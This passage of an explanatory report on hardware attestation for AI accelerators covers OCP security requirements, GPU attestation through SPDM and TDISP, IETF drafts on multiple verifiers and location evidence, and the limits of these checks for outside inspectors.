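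A companion list by Hummel (2026) matches requirements to types of product. Accelerators have to meet the general rules for all equipment as well as those on memory and roots of trust. The main obligations are these:

- Signed firmware. The manufacturer must sign production firmware with a method designed to withstand quantum computers. The accelerator must check the signature before running or installing the firmware and must refuse to go back to older versions.

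- Measurement. A root of trust must measure everything that affects security, including settings and whether debugging is on. The accelerator must report the results on request through SPDM, a protocol that devices use to identify themselves and send measurements.

- Recovery. The owner must be able to repair corrupted firmware without physical access, so that an attacker cannot disable thousands of machines at once.

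- Separation of customers. The owner must be able to stop data leaking between customers who share an accelerator, prevent one of them from blocking the others, and erase all user data between uses.

- Resistance to physical attack. The accelerator must encrypt its memory, and its root of trust must withstand electrical interference and attempts to read keys from power use or emissions. If the machine is in a third party's data centre or supports confidential computing, it must also encrypt its PCIe links, the connections between the processor and its devices.

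- Operating limits. Hardware must enforce limits on temperature, power and clock speed, because an intruder who controlled the software could otherwise destroy the chip.

The provisions on signatures, measurement and recovery make NIST's three requirements conditions of purchase. An accelerator outside a server must meet further requirements, including a dedicated root of trust for the whole platform. S.O.L.I.D. lists Caliptra as the preferred option for this but does not require it.

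The requirements leave room for judgement. Hummel describes them as practical guidance that vendors should follow in spirit, and states that products may contain known vulnerabilities. Buyers decide case by case whether the risk is acceptable. Vendors declare their own compliance, and according to Tetrel, reviewers check these declarations during S.A.F.E. reviews. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* adds that a reviewer records whether a device that does not meet a requirement is still secure. It also predicts that S.O.L.I.D. and S.A.F.E. will become the default basis for corporate purchasing, but the article promotes a review service from Keysight, which would benefit if that happened.

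At least one requirement was ahead of the available standards. S.O.L.I.D. requires SPDM version 1.5 or later. Seven months later, the CHIPS Alliance's preview of a conference talk still described a feature that its backers expected to add to version 1.5, which suggests that the version was not yet finished. In January, a vendor could aim for version 1.5 but probably could not fully comply.

### Why the requirements took hold quickly

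S.A.F.E. went from a first draft in 2021 to version 1.0 in September 2023, which is similar to the two years or more an IETF document commonly takes. Nearly eight years passed between NIST's guideline and S.O.L.I.D. Adoption was faster. AMD and SK hynix were working on reports when S.A.F.E. launched, and Google, Microsoft and AMD had committed to Caliptra before the first chips reached the market.

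One reason is that a few large buyers helped write the texts. Bryan Kelly of Microsoft edited *Hardware Secure Boot*, one of the Open Compute Project's 2020 specifications, and employees of Google, Facebook and Intel also contributed to it. Kelly then helped lead S.A.F.E. with two people from Google, according to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E* page. These companies knew what their own data centres needed, and the project's steering committee could approve a specification without a vote by national bodies. A supplier that ignored the specification risked losing some of its largest customers.

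Microsoft can also refuse products that it does not buy, because it signs other companies' start-up programs so that they can run on PCs and servers with secure boot. These include the programs built into many expansion cards. Under *Microsoft UEFI Signing Requirements* by kevintremblay (2021), which Microsoft has since updated, companies seeking a signature from 20 October 2025 must have a S.A.F.E. review of at least scope 1 every 12 months. They need a new one sooner if someone finds a vulnerability or the code changes substantially. The main exception is for certain small boot programs that a separate board already reviews. Within two years of the launch of S.A.F.E., a voluntary review had become a condition for running start-up programs on most machines that use Microsoft's signing keys.

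Suppliers had their own reasons to cooperate. One review could replace several private audits, and suppliers no longer had to show source code to each customer's auditor. The flexible wording of S.O.L.I.D. also left less to argue about than the exact message formats in CoRIM. But that flexibility also means two buyers can read the same report and reach different decisions.

### The slower route through FIPS 140-3

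After a laboratory tests a cryptographic module against FIPS 140-3, the manufacturer waits for two government bodies, NIST and its Canadian partner, to issue a validation certificate. In 2024 that wait commonly exceeded a year. A company that releases firmware every three months would issue six more versions during an 18-month wait, and a change to the validated module may need further approval. Agencies may then have to choose between a certified version and a newer one with security fixes.

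NIST introduced interim validations in 2024 to reduce the backlog. They involve a shorter review and lead to certificates that last two years instead of the usual five. The backlog came partly from the change of standard, because NIST had set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving remaining certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list. Agencies are not supposed to rely on modules on that list for new purchases.

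| | S.A.F.E. | FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A device's design and firmware, sometimes with physical tests | A cryptographic module |
| Who pays | Device maker | Module maker |
| Who examines it | A reviewer from an approved list | An accredited laboratory |
| Who judges the result | Each buyer | NIST and its Canadian partner |
| What is public | Scope and short-form report, including remaining flaws | Certificate and a description of the module's security rules |
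| Main source of delay | The review itself and any fixes | The government queue, commonly over a year in 2024 |

S.A.F.E. avoids the queue because no central office has to approve each product. It also gives federal buyers less certainty, because they have to interpret a S.A.F.E. report but only have to check for a FIPS certificate. FIPS validation cannot replace S.A.F.E., because it does not cover the firmware around the module. S.O.L.I.D. leaves it to an expert to decide whether a product needs FIPS validation, and many products still will. Samsung employees were due to discuss the gaps between L.O.C.K. and the FIPS requirements at the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit.

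### Whom the requirements protect

Critics can object that buyers wrote these rules for themselves. A cloud company wants protection against intruders, careless suppliers and dishonest customers, but a government inspector checking how the company uses its accelerators has to treat the company itself as the possible adversary.

Much in the texts supports the objection. In the 2020 design, the owner decides which firmware signers and measurements to accept. S.O.L.I.D. encourages manufacturers to let customers add their own signature to firmware, and Caliptra 2.1 supports code that the owner has endorsed. Vendors must report vulnerabilities to their customers but need not report them to a regulator. S.O.L.I.D. does not require an accelerator to record the work it does, prove its location or answer a challenge from an outside body.

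Some requirements would make inspection harder. Erasing all data between customers protects their privacy, but it also removes traces of earlier work. Securely retiring a device requires destroying its private keys, after which the chip can no longer prove its identity. For servers in racks, the rule on physical access covers attacks through the front panel, which people can reach during normal operation, but not attacks by an operator who could open the case.

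But cloud customers, who are outsiders too, also benefit. The S.A.F.E. framework states that ideally neither data-centre companies nor their customers should have to trust a single entity. The rules on encrypted links apply specifically when the equipment is in someone else's building. Google and AMD engineers are also working on a way for customers to install their own identity certificates on hardware they rent, and expect Caliptra to support it.

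Governments and researchers can also read Caliptra's public code and compare a firmware hash with a published review. S.O.L.I.D. recommends, but does not require, a public log of the firmware that each manufacturer signs, which would make it harder to secretly give one customer a special version. An operator could also forward an accelerator's signed measurements to an inspector. The inspector would still have to trust the chip maker's keys and would need a law or an agreement that required the operator to forward the measurements.

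## From processors to AI accelerators: attesting a machine built from many vendors' parts

A server's processor can attest to what software a protected virtual machine started with, but GPUs or other accelerators do most of the arithmetic in AI work. Suppose the operator of a rented server installs a GPU with altered firmware that copies every model it runs. The processor's evidence would still be valid, because it covers the virtual machine's initial contents and not the GPU's firmware.

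A GPU's evidence is also incomplete by itself. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), NVIDIA's protection works only with a protected virtual machine on a processor such as Intel's or AMD's. A relying party therefore needs evidence from both chips and needs to know that they are connected to each other.

Processor makers at first kept all devices out of protected memory. AMD (2023) explains that its protected virtual machines divide their memory into a private part and a shared part, which the operator's software can read. The processor treats every device as if it belonged to the operator, so a GPU can reach only the shared part. The virtual machine has to copy its data into a shared area called a bounce buffer, from which the GPU reads it.

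*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA made this safe by encrypting the data in the buffer. But the copying can slow the work down, and every accelerator maker that takes this approach needs its own protocol for protecting the data.

The alternative is to let the virtual machine check a device and then give it access to private memory. This depends on specifications from two industry bodies. DMTF, which writes standards for managing computers, maintains SPDM, the protocol that devices use to identify themselves and report measurements. PCI-SIG maintains PCIe, the usual connection between a processor and its devices, and the specifications for encrypting that connection and assigning a device to a virtual machine.

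### How a virtual machine accepts a GPU

AMD's description of its own design shows how the parts fit together.

1. Identification. A security module in the processor opens an SPDM connection to a similar module in the GPU. The GPU sends its certificates and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two modules then agree on session keys. The operator's software carries their later messages but cannot read or change them.

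2. Encryption of the link. Over this session, the modules agree on further keys for Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), PCI-SIG's method for protecting PCIe traffic. Only the GPU and the processor's PCIe port hold these keys. A switch between them sees encrypted data and cannot alter it unnoticed.

3. Locking. One GPU can present several interfaces, each for a different virtual machine. Under PCI-SIG's TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), the processor's module has the GPU lock the interface meant for this virtual machine. The operator's software can then no longer change its settings.

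4. Inspection. The virtual machine receives the GPU's certificates, its measurements and a report on the locked interface. It can judge them itself or send them to an outside verifier. The interface report includes the memory addresses of the GPU's control registers. Without a way to check these, the operator could supply an address that led to its own memory, and the virtual machine would write its secrets there.

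5. Acceptance. If the virtual machine is satisfied, it tells the processor that it trusts the GPU. The interface starts running, and the GPU can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. AMD's hardware checks each request so that the GPU cannot reach another virtual machine's memory.

Locking has to come before inspection. Otherwise the operator could present harmless settings and change them after the virtual machine had approved them.

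The GPU's own firmware enforces the lock, so the virtual machine can rely on the lock only if the firmware's measurement matches a version that somebody has examined and judged sound.

### Who owns the parts and which products have them

| Part | Owner | Products with support in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected virtual machines | Each processor maker | Intel processors with TDX, AMD processors with SEV-SNP |
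| SPDM | DMTF | NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, among many other devices |
| IDE and TDISP | PCI-SIG | Recent server processors, including AMD's fifth-generation EPYC and Intel's Xeon 6; NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs |
| Encrypted links between GPUs | NVIDIA | Blackwell servers with up to eight GPUs; Vera Rubin racks |

DMTF had released an early version of SPDM by May 2019 and designed it for other standards bodies to build on, according to Firmware Security's *DMTF releases Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) spec* (2019). PCI-SIG used SPDM in TDISP, an optional addition to PCIe. Solomon's *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (January 2023) reported that PCI-SIG had recently issued TDISP after almost two years of work.

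SPDM has since become an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706:2026. ISO/IEC (2026) adopted it through its process for publicly available specifications, which the Trusted Computing Group had used for the TPM. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), dates from April 2025, and DMTF announced the standard's publication in March 2026.

The international text was already out of date by then. It contains SPDM version 1.3.1, from July 2024, but DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* page lists version 1.4.0, from May 2025. Products can still work together, because two SPDM devices begin by negotiating a version both support. But a buyer who cites only the ISO/IEC number cannot count on newer features, such as the protection against quantum computers that DMTF (2025) and its partner bodies announced in June 2025.

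A customer can use TDISP only if the processor and GPU both support it, any PCIe switch between them passes encrypted traffic through, and the operating system manages the process. According to the tutorial *PCIe Security*, the basic Linux infrastructure arrived only in version 6.19, about three years after PCI-SIG added TDISP to the PCIe specification. In August 2025, the Blackwell modes described in NVIDIA's release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) still used bounce buffers.

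Device makers also need to test their products against each processor. Intel publishes a program for this, the *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility*, which checks whether a device's SPDM, IDE and TDISP functions work with Intel's components. Passing this test does not show that the device will work with an AMD processor or that its firmware is secure.

NVIDIA has increased the number of GPUs it can protect together. In August 2025, a protected virtual machine could use one Blackwell GPU, one Hopper GPU or all eight Hopper GPUs in a server, but the links between the eight GPUs were unencrypted. By mid-2026, NVIDIA offered confidential computing across up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted links.

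The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends this protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them and is the first product to do so for a whole rack. Tech Edt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it was in production by June 2026. NVIDIA designed the processors, the GPUs and the links between them, so it could make them work together without waiting for an outside standard. Customers who want to combine parts from different makers still depend on the common specifications.

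Physical attacks that researchers published in 2025 undermined some deployed attestation. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks on memory from their threat models, the lists of attacks that their products should withstand, and rely on the data centre to keep attackers away from the hardware. They also do not guarantee that a protected virtual machine will keep running, since the operator can always switch it off. These exclusions may be acceptable to a customer who trusts the cloud company's physical security, but they are a serious problem for an inspector who suspects the operator, because the operator controls physical access. Link encryption protects traffic between the processor and the GPU against some physical attacks but does not remove this problem.

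### One token for all the devices

SPDM delivers a device's evidence to the machine it is plugged into, but an outside verifier also needs that evidence in a format it can read. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes a profile of the IETF's attestation token for this purpose. The token contains a nonce and a separate entry for each device assigned to the virtual machine.

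In the draft's example, the device name "spdm:ACME:WIDGET:0123456789" combines the manufacturer, model and serial number from the device's certificate. The device's entry holds its measurements, its certificates or both, and can also include the interface report from TDISP.

Suppose a virtual machine has a GPU and a network card. The verifier sends a nonce to the lead attester, a program in the virtual machine, which passes it to the processor and both devices and collects their evidence. The lead attester then puts all the evidence into a single package, using the IETF's common wrapper for attestation messages, signs it, and sends it to the verifier. Veraison, the open-source verifier project, already has a program that works this way.

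The profile makes the device's own signature on its measurements optional. Without that signature, the verifier must rely on the lead attester's report that the measurements came from the GPU. This may be enough for a customer who has checked the software in the virtual machine. An inspector who distrusts the software's author should require the GPU's signature and the record of messages it covers, both of which the token can carry.

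Older devices are another weak point. The profile lets a token list PCIe devices that do not support SPDM, so that owners can keep using them until they have secure replacements. Such an entry needs only two numbers that identify the maker and the model, and the device does not sign them. An entry for an old network card suggests that the machine contains one, but the verifier can't check whether the card is genuine or what firmware it runs. The verifier can refuse any machine with such an entry, although this may exclude a lot of working equipment.

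The profile does not yet cover accelerators on the same chip as the processor, or devices connected by CXL, an alternative to PCIe. It also leaves out moving a running virtual machine from one server to another, because SPDM does not address it. Poirier and colleagues warn that a token can reveal what kind of computation a customer is running and let others track the work from one machine to another. An inspector might want this information, but a cloud customer would usually want to keep it from outsiders.

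*An EAT Profile for Device Attestation* (Poirier and Fossati, 2025) first appeared in June 2025. On 28 August 2026, Smith asked the IETF's attestation group whether it supported the work and gave participants two weeks to reply (*Call for adoption*, 2026). By 25 September the group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption came 15 months after the first draft, about as long as it had taken for CoRIM.

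The Open Compute Project has a separate token profile. OpenPRoT's *Attestation* describes how open-source firmware for a server's main root of trust uses this profile. The firmware requests evidence from accelerators, network cards and other devices over SPDM, and can check it inside the server without an internet connection. It reads the Open Compute Project's format directly but needs a plugin for each manufacturer's own format, so translation will still be necessary until manufacturers change their devices.

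### Several verifiers for one machine

A single verifier may be unable to judge all the evidence, even if it arrives in one package, because it would need reference values, trusted keys and a policy for every type of component. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why this is difficult. A data centre might add thousands of chips of a new type, and the verifier's owner would have to update the verifier to handle them. Building one verifier for every combination may cost too much. Some manufacturers may also refuse to share their reference values or policies.

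The draft describes two basic ways to divide the work:

- In the hierarchical pattern, a lead verifier splits the evidence into parts and sends each part to the verifier for that component. It then combines their results. The rented server described earlier works much like this, with Intel's service in the lead and NVIDIA's service judging the GPUs.

- In the cascaded pattern, each verifier judges the part it understands and passes the evidence and the results so far to the next one. The last verifier combines the results and sends them back along the chain.

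Dealing with one lead verifier is easier for a relying party, but an attacker who controls that verifier can approve a bad machine. In a cascade, an attacker who controls any verifier can drop evidence or insert a false result. The draft requires encrypted connections in both patterns and recommends that verifiers attest to each other before exchanging evidence. In the hierarchical pattern, each component's verifier must also sign its result.

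Splitting verification among several verifiers can protect privacy if each sees only the evidence it needs, but it can also weaken privacy because more organisations learn something about the machine.

Two companies could still follow the draft and build systems that can't work together, because it specifies no message format and no method for the lead verifier to choose the others. It also leaves the overall verdict to the lead verifier's policy. If the processor and GPUs pass but the network card's verifier does not respond, one lead verifier might accept the machine and another might reject it.

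*Handling multiple verifiers in RATS architecture* (Zhang, Labiod and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier proposal, posted in July 2024. Jun Zhang of Huawei presented the newer draft to the IETF group in November 2025, with a processor and a GPU as the first use case. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Muhammad Usama Sardar asked why manufacturers were unwilling to release their policies, and said this was bad for open-source software. Zhang replied that manufacturers regarded the policies as intellectual property and did not want others to know them. Yogesh Deshpande of Arm, who co-wrote the draft, added that cost was also a consideration.

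When asked about a call for adoption, Kathleen Moriarty, one of the chairs, said the group needed to clear its queue of existing documents first. The participants then answered a poll on whether to adopt the draft once the queue was shorter. Sardar voted no because he thought the design made security and privacy problems worse, and he wanted the draft to cover them properly before adoption. Henk Birkholz invited him to suggest text. Thomas Fossati said work on the hierarchical pattern had already begun in Veraison.

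The group's own first version appeared on 5 May 2026, six months after that meeting. It includes a long section on security, and its authors thank Sardar for his review. The IETF group's July agenda listed the draft as a working group document and set aside ten minutes for an update and future plans.

Sardar's question about secret policies remains open, because cost can explain why each manufacturer runs its own verifier but not why it keeps the rules secret. Secrecy could improve security, since Deshpande and colleagues warn that attackers who know a policy could use it to manipulate the verdict. But a relying party that cannot read the policy has to take the verdict on trust. For example, a government might learn that a manufacturer's service had approved a GPU without knowing whether the service accepts firmware with a known vulnerability. Manufacturers could reduce this problem by publishing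 the main rules or letting an independent reviewer examine them.

The group also had not settled on how to describe the machines. At the same meeting, Michael Richardson presented a draft that sorts machines with several attesters into classes, because RFC 9334 does not cover all the ways people combine attesters. One participant objected that the classes were simple compared with reality. Richardson answered that he was aiming to cover 90% of cases.

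### How Google checks machines with many roots of trust

Google already attests machines of this kind in its own data centres. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes servers in which one root of trust measures what starts on the main processor and another measures what starts on a network card. The system works as follows:

1. When staff assemble or repair a machine, Google's management software records which roots of trust it should contain. It combines this record with the list of approved software and produces a signed policy for that one machine. For each root of trust, the policy gives the expected hardware identity, firmware version and measurements.

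2. The software stores the policy on the machine itself. The verifier checks the policy's signature and makes sure that Google has not revoked it, so an attacker who controls the machine cannot substitute a more lenient policy or an old one.

3. Before the machine receives work, the verifier sends a nonce to each root of trust. A component on the machine carries the requests and replies, but it can't forge the signed measurements.

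4. The verifier compares the replies with the policy. If everything matches, the machine receives short-lived credentials that allow it to run jobs and handle user data.

This check is stricter than a test for genuine parts because it also checks the hardware identity. If someone replaced a network card with another genuine card of the same model and firmware, the serial number would be wrong and the machine would fail. After a legitimate repair, the machine passes because Google updates the policy.

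According to Google, most failures come from bugs in software updates, though attackers may cause some. Google automatically stops an update if failures start to rise, and tries to repair the affected machines by reinstalling their software. No machine returns to customer work until it passes.

Google's system shows that attestation with several roots of trust can be a routine part of running data centres. But Google avoids the hardest disagreements between companies because it owns the machines, writes the policies, runs the verifier and acts on the result. It also uses internal interfaces for much of the process, although it contributes to public standards such as Redfish, DMTF's interface for managing servers. An outside inspector would need access to the policies and a reason to trust whoever signed them.

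### What is missing for clusters of thousands of accelerators

A training cluster with 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 servers of eight GPUs each, or 139 Vera Rubin racks. Existing products can attest individual servers, and NVIDIA now offers protection for whole racks. But 1,250 valid results do not show that the servers belong to one cluster or worked on the same training run. Neither IETF draft defines a statement about the cluster as a whole.

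Such a statement would need a list of members. Somebody has to define when a server joins a training run and what happens when a technician replaces a broken GPU. The list also has to be tied to the job, so that an operator cannot present healthy servers to the verifier and run the work on others. In principle, lead verifiers could be layered, with one for each rack and another for the whole cluster. The draft on several verifiers allows its patterns to be combined, but the messages between such layers remain unspecified.

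The network is another gap, because TDISP protects the connection between a processor and its devices but not the data that a large training run sends between servers. GPUs commonly speed up this transfer by exchanging data directly with network cards through GPUDirect RDMA, which NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list as incompatible with confidential computing. Tech Edt reports that, for Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's networking software can encrypt data at up to 800 gigabits per second. Encryption stops others from reading the data, but a verifier would also need evidence from the network cards and switches, and a record of which machines they connect.

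Rules for combining results also become harder to set at this scale. Suppose each of the 10,000 GPUs has an independent 0.1% chance of failing for an innocent reason, such as a faulty update. On average, ten would fail, and the chance that all pass is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A rule that rejects the cluster after any failure would therefore reject almost every honest operator. Requiring only 99% to pass would solve that problem but let a dishonest operator run altered firmware on up to 100 GPUs.

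A better rule might exclude each failed GPU from the job until it passes, as Google does with whole machines. The verifier would then have to confirm that the operator had disconnected it. A training run can also last for months, and a check on the first day can't detect firmware installed in the third week. A standard would have to specify how often to repeat the checks, whether the work must stop during them, and how long a GPU may go without a valid result.

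## Proving where a machine is: a location draft at the IETF

A server can pass every check described so far and still be in the wrong country, which matters under some laws. Since 2018, for example, India's central bank has required payment companies to store their payment data only in India. A bank that rents servers often has to accept the cloud company's region label or infer the location from the servers' internet addresses, which an operator can disguise by routing traffic through another country.

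*Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes evidence that comes from the hardware instead. The Internet-Draft defines V-PEA, a profile of the IETF's attestation architecture. Its file name, draft-lkspa-rats-verifiable-geo-fence, comes from an earlier version. The six authors work for JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Telefonica, Oracle, the network company Aryaka and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT.

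The sponsors want to keep regulated work inside approved borders. A company could, for example, release a decryption key or a model's weights only to a partner's server in the right country, or allow system administrators to work only from certain places. An inspector checking compliance with an AI treaty could use the same kind of evidence, but that is not among the draft's stated purposes, and the design depends on the parties broadly wanting the same thing. Under the draft, for instance, the platform's own administrator or someone in its supply chain could supply the boundaries of the approved zone.

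### One signature for software and location

If software and location were reported separately, an operator could present a clean software report from a server in Singapore alongside a location reading from a machine in Mumbai. V-PEA prevents this by having the server's Trusted Platform Module sign both together.

Suppose an Indian bank will release a key only to an approved server in India.

1. The bank's key service, the relying party, chooses a nonce. The verifier passes it to the server.

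2. A program on the server, called the agent, gets a reading from a satellite receiver. It consists of a latitude of 19.08, a longitude of 72.88 and an accuracy of 10 metres.

3. The agent hashes the reading. It also hashes the module's public key together with the receiver's serial number and type, to record which receiver belongs to this machine.

4. The agent combines seven items: the public key, the two hashes, the nonce, the time, a hash of the agent's own program, and a label that states whether the location is open or hidden. It hashes them all to get a single value, Q.

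5. The module signs Q together with the state of its registers, which reflects the software that started the machine.

6. The verifier recalculates Q from the seven items and checks that it matches the signed value. It then checks the signature, compares the registers and the agent's hash with reference values, and tests whether the point is inside the zone.

If the operator substitutes a reading from another machine, the reading's hash changes, which changes Q, so the signature no longer matches. An old report fails because it contains the wrong nonce. The relying party chooses the nonce itself, unlike in the rented-server example, and the verifier's result must identify the nonce and time it applies to.

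The module signs any Q that the software gives it, so an altered agent could insert a false reading before the module signs. The check on the agent's hash should catch this, provided the machine's earlier software measured the agent accurately.

If the owner does not trust the server's operating system, Krishnan and colleagues recommend sending the nonce and the evidence through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer used for remote repairs. The owner then has to trust the controller and its network. For cloud machines, the draft also allows a simpler arrangement, where the location typically comes from the provider's statement about its region. This may satisfy a customer who trusts the provider but adds little otherwise.

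The evidence describes a server with a module and a location source, and a data centre may have few such servers. The draft suggests that a few hosts could act as location anchors for a whole cluster, but it leaves later documents to specify how to show that other machines are near an anchor. The module's signature also doesn't identify the accelerators in the server, so an inspector would need additional evidence like the device tokens described in the previous section.

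### Hiding the point but proving the zone

The agent can send a zero-knowledge proof instead of the machine's coordinates. The proof lets a verifier confirm that the coordinates lie inside an approved zone without learning what they are.

A simplified example shows how this can work. Suppose the zone covers latitudes 48 to 55, measured in whole degrees, and the machine is at 52. The prover, the program that makes the proof, has to show that neither 52 − 48 nor 55 − 52 is negative. It writes each difference as a sum of the numbers 4, 2 and 1, using each at most once:

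- 52 − 48 = 4
- 55 − 52 = 2 + 1

These three numbers can produce every total from 0 to 7 and no others. Both sums therefore exist only if the latitude is between 48 and 55. At latitude 45 the first difference would be −3, which no such sum can equal.

For each of the three numbers, the prover records b = 1 if it used the number and b = 0 if it did not. The equation b(b − 1) = 0 rules out any other value. The question about location is now a set of equations, and the prover has to show that it knows a solution without disclosing it.

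Plonky2, the proof system the draft specifies, does this with hashes. The prover encodes its calculation in a much longer list of numbers, mixes in random values to hide the originals, and commits to the list by hashing it. It must then reveal the entries at unpredictable positions. The encoding spreads any error across much of the list, so a modest number of checks will almost certainly find it.

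The full proof stays on a server, and the evidence contains its web address. The module's signature covers a hash of the proof. The verifier downloads the proof, compares its hash with the signed one, and must reject the evidence if they differ or the download fails.

A valid proof can still prove the wrong thing if the programmer defined the zone incorrectly. In the example, a machine at latitude 55.4 is about 44 kilometres outside the zone, but rounding to whole degrees would let it pass. Krishnan and colleagues therefore require an independent audit of the code that defines the boundary.

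They also consider the proof unnecessary for most data centres, whose addresses are often public or written into contracts. It is more useful for phones and other equipment that could reveal where a person is. A government might want to use it to hide where a sensitive site is from a foreign inspector. But the inspector could not then visit the site or look for it in satellite images, and would depend even more on the agent and the sensor.

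### What the signature cannot show

The signature shows that nobody changed the reading after the module sealed it, but not that the sensor received true information. Suppose the bank's cloud company secretly moves the server to Singapore and transmits false satellite signals inside the building, so that the receiver calculates a position in Mumbai. The signature on that false location is still valid, because the receiver, the agent and the module all worked correctly.

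Krishnan and colleagues call this a "fundamental limitation" and forbid implementers to rely on the module alone as evidence of correct location. Ordinary satellite signals carry no authentication, and radio equipment can imitate or replay them. The draft recommends that receivers use Europe's Galileo system, which offers cryptographically authenticated signals, compare several satellite systems, and check for sudden jumps in position. As a further defence, a mobile phone company can supply a signed statement of where its network located the machine's modem.

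The draft gives four levels of trust as an illustration:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Low | One satellite reading without authentication |
| Medium | Several satellite systems with checks for anomalies, or the mobile network's statement alone |
| High | Authenticated satellite signals, or medium-level satellite evidence plus the mobile network's statement |
| Highest | Authenticated satellite signals, the mobile network's statement and checks for anomalies |

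Combining satellites with a mobile network is supposed to force an attacker to deceive two independent channels. That is a reasonable defense against an outsider with a radio transmitter. But an operator who controls the building could more easily leave both the receiver and the modem in Mumbai and forward their data to the server in Singapore. Both channels would then report the sensors' true location, which would be wrong for the server. Authenticated signals would not help, because they prove who sent a message but not where the server is.

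V-PEA does not measure the distance between sensor and server. The hash of the receiver's serial number links the two but does not prove that they are physically together. The draft assumes that someone has confirmed the sensor's integrity separately, for example through a hardware inventory. An inspector who suspected the operator would need seals, visits or some other physical check.

Another weakness is that the phone company's signature covers only the location data, not the nonce, the time or the module's key. When the data are plain coordinates, the signature alone doesn't show when the company made the statement or which server it concerns, so the verifier again has to rely on the agent to attach the right statement. The draft also warns that a phone company might lie under pressure. This would matter in a dispute between states, since the company would usually be subject to the government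 whose data centres were under inspection.

The public reference software is a harmless example of the problem. It tries a mobile network first, then a satellite receiver, and can fall back on a location that someone typed into a settings file. The typed location is convenient for a demonstration, but the module will sign it just as it would a measured one.

Proposals to track exported chips rely on timing a signed reply, which requires no location sensor. V-PEA allows such measurements but does not specify how to make them. For now, the profile is best suited to catching configuration mistakes, misleading internet addresses and outside attackers. It protects much less well against an operator willing to move hardware and deceive the sensors.

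### From workload identity to attestation

The proposal began in 2025 in a different IETF group, Workload Identity in Multi System Environments, which works on how programs identify themselves to one another. A June 2025 copy, which the IETF participants who wrote it published on a public code site (IETF, 2025), dealt mainly with stolen bearer tokens. A bearer token is a digital pass that works for anyone who holds it. If the pass worked only on an approved machine in an approved place, a thief elsewhere could not use it.

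The sponsors also brought the idea to the attestation group that year. Their IETF slides gave data residency rules as the motive and AI inference in a "sovereign cloud" as the example. In November, the IETF agenda listed a joint 15-minute slot for Michael Richardson and Ram Krishnan on geographic evidence and results.

The text changed its title, group and intended status over the following months:

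| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2025 | Workload identity, 03 | Titled *Zero-Trust Sovereign AI*; intended to be informational |
| Early March 2026 | Workload identity, 04 | New title about privacy and geofencing; labelled for the attestation group |
| Mid-March 2026 | Attestation, 00 | New file name; intended to become a standard |
| 30 April 2026 | Attestation, 01 | Same title |
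| 23 May 2026 | Attestation, 02 | Renamed V-PEA, with a wider scope |
| 13 June 2026 | Attestation, 03 | Henk Birkholz joins as co-author |

*Zero-Trust Sovereign AI* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, October 2025) was a framework for protecting workloads. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, March 2026) was a candidate standard that other companies could implement. It also moved the proposal into the group that defines evidence and attestation results. In May, Krishnan and colleagues dropped the word "geofencing" from the title and presented the software and the location as equal parts of one claim about a machine's environment.

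The authors asked for adoption at the attestation group's meeting on 18 March 2026. The IETF agenda listed the item as "Adoption" and allotted Diego Lopez of Telefonica 15 minutes. In slides published by the IETF, the authors asked participants whether the division of roles was right and whether anyone wanted to help write the missing documents on proximity. The location draft did not become a group document in May, though the draft on several verifiers, which was also up for adoption and came just before it on the agenda, did.

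The wider scope may have made the request harder to settle, because participants who had considered a geofencing proposal in March faced a broader one by the end of May. Birkholz, the new co-author, helped write the attestation architecture and many of the group's other documents. Ned Smith, another co-author, is one of the group's chairs. IETF chairs normally leave decisions about their own drafts to a co-chair, so his support does not amount to the group's approval.

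The group scheduled ten minutes for V-PEA, half of them for questions, at its Vienna meeting on 22 July, and the proceedings include slides on the draft (IETF, 2026). That day Kathleen Moriarty, the other chair, issued a call to adopt the profile for devices assigned to virtual machines. The IETF mailing list shows no similar call for either location draft by 28 July. V-PEA was still an individual draft in August.

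The next IETF meeting was scheduled for 14 to 20 November 2026 in San Francisco (IETF Administration LLC, 2025). It is unconfirmed whether the group discussed V-PEA there or decided anything about adoption afterwards. Version 03 expires on 15 December 2026 unless the authors replace it first, though they could also post a new version after that date.

### A separate draft for the verifier's conclusion

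V-PEA describes the evidence that a machine sends to a verifier. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026; draft-richardson-rats-geographic-results) covers only the result that the verifier then sends to the relying party. For the server in Mumbai, the result could contain the country code IN, the code for the state of Maharashtra and the name of the city. The city is optional, but a verifier that includes it must also give the state and the country.

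Richardson argues that a relying party seldom needs coordinates, because they can reveal private information and the party usually wants to know only whether the machine is in an acceptable place. The format can also describe a position inside a building, down to the floor, room, cabinet and shelf, or indicate that one machine is near another.

The draft deliberately does not specify how to reach these conclusions. A verifier might use satellites, a mobile network, V-PEA or the delay along a cable. Light travels about 20 centimetres through optical fibre in a nanosecond, so a round trip of one nanosecond would put two machines within about 10 centimetres of each other. Richardson uses a more cautious figure of one metre.

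An appendix does describe one method, a visit by a human auditor. It is intended for facts that a device cannot determine for itself.

1. The auditor finds the machine, notes its position and connects a tablet to it with a cable.

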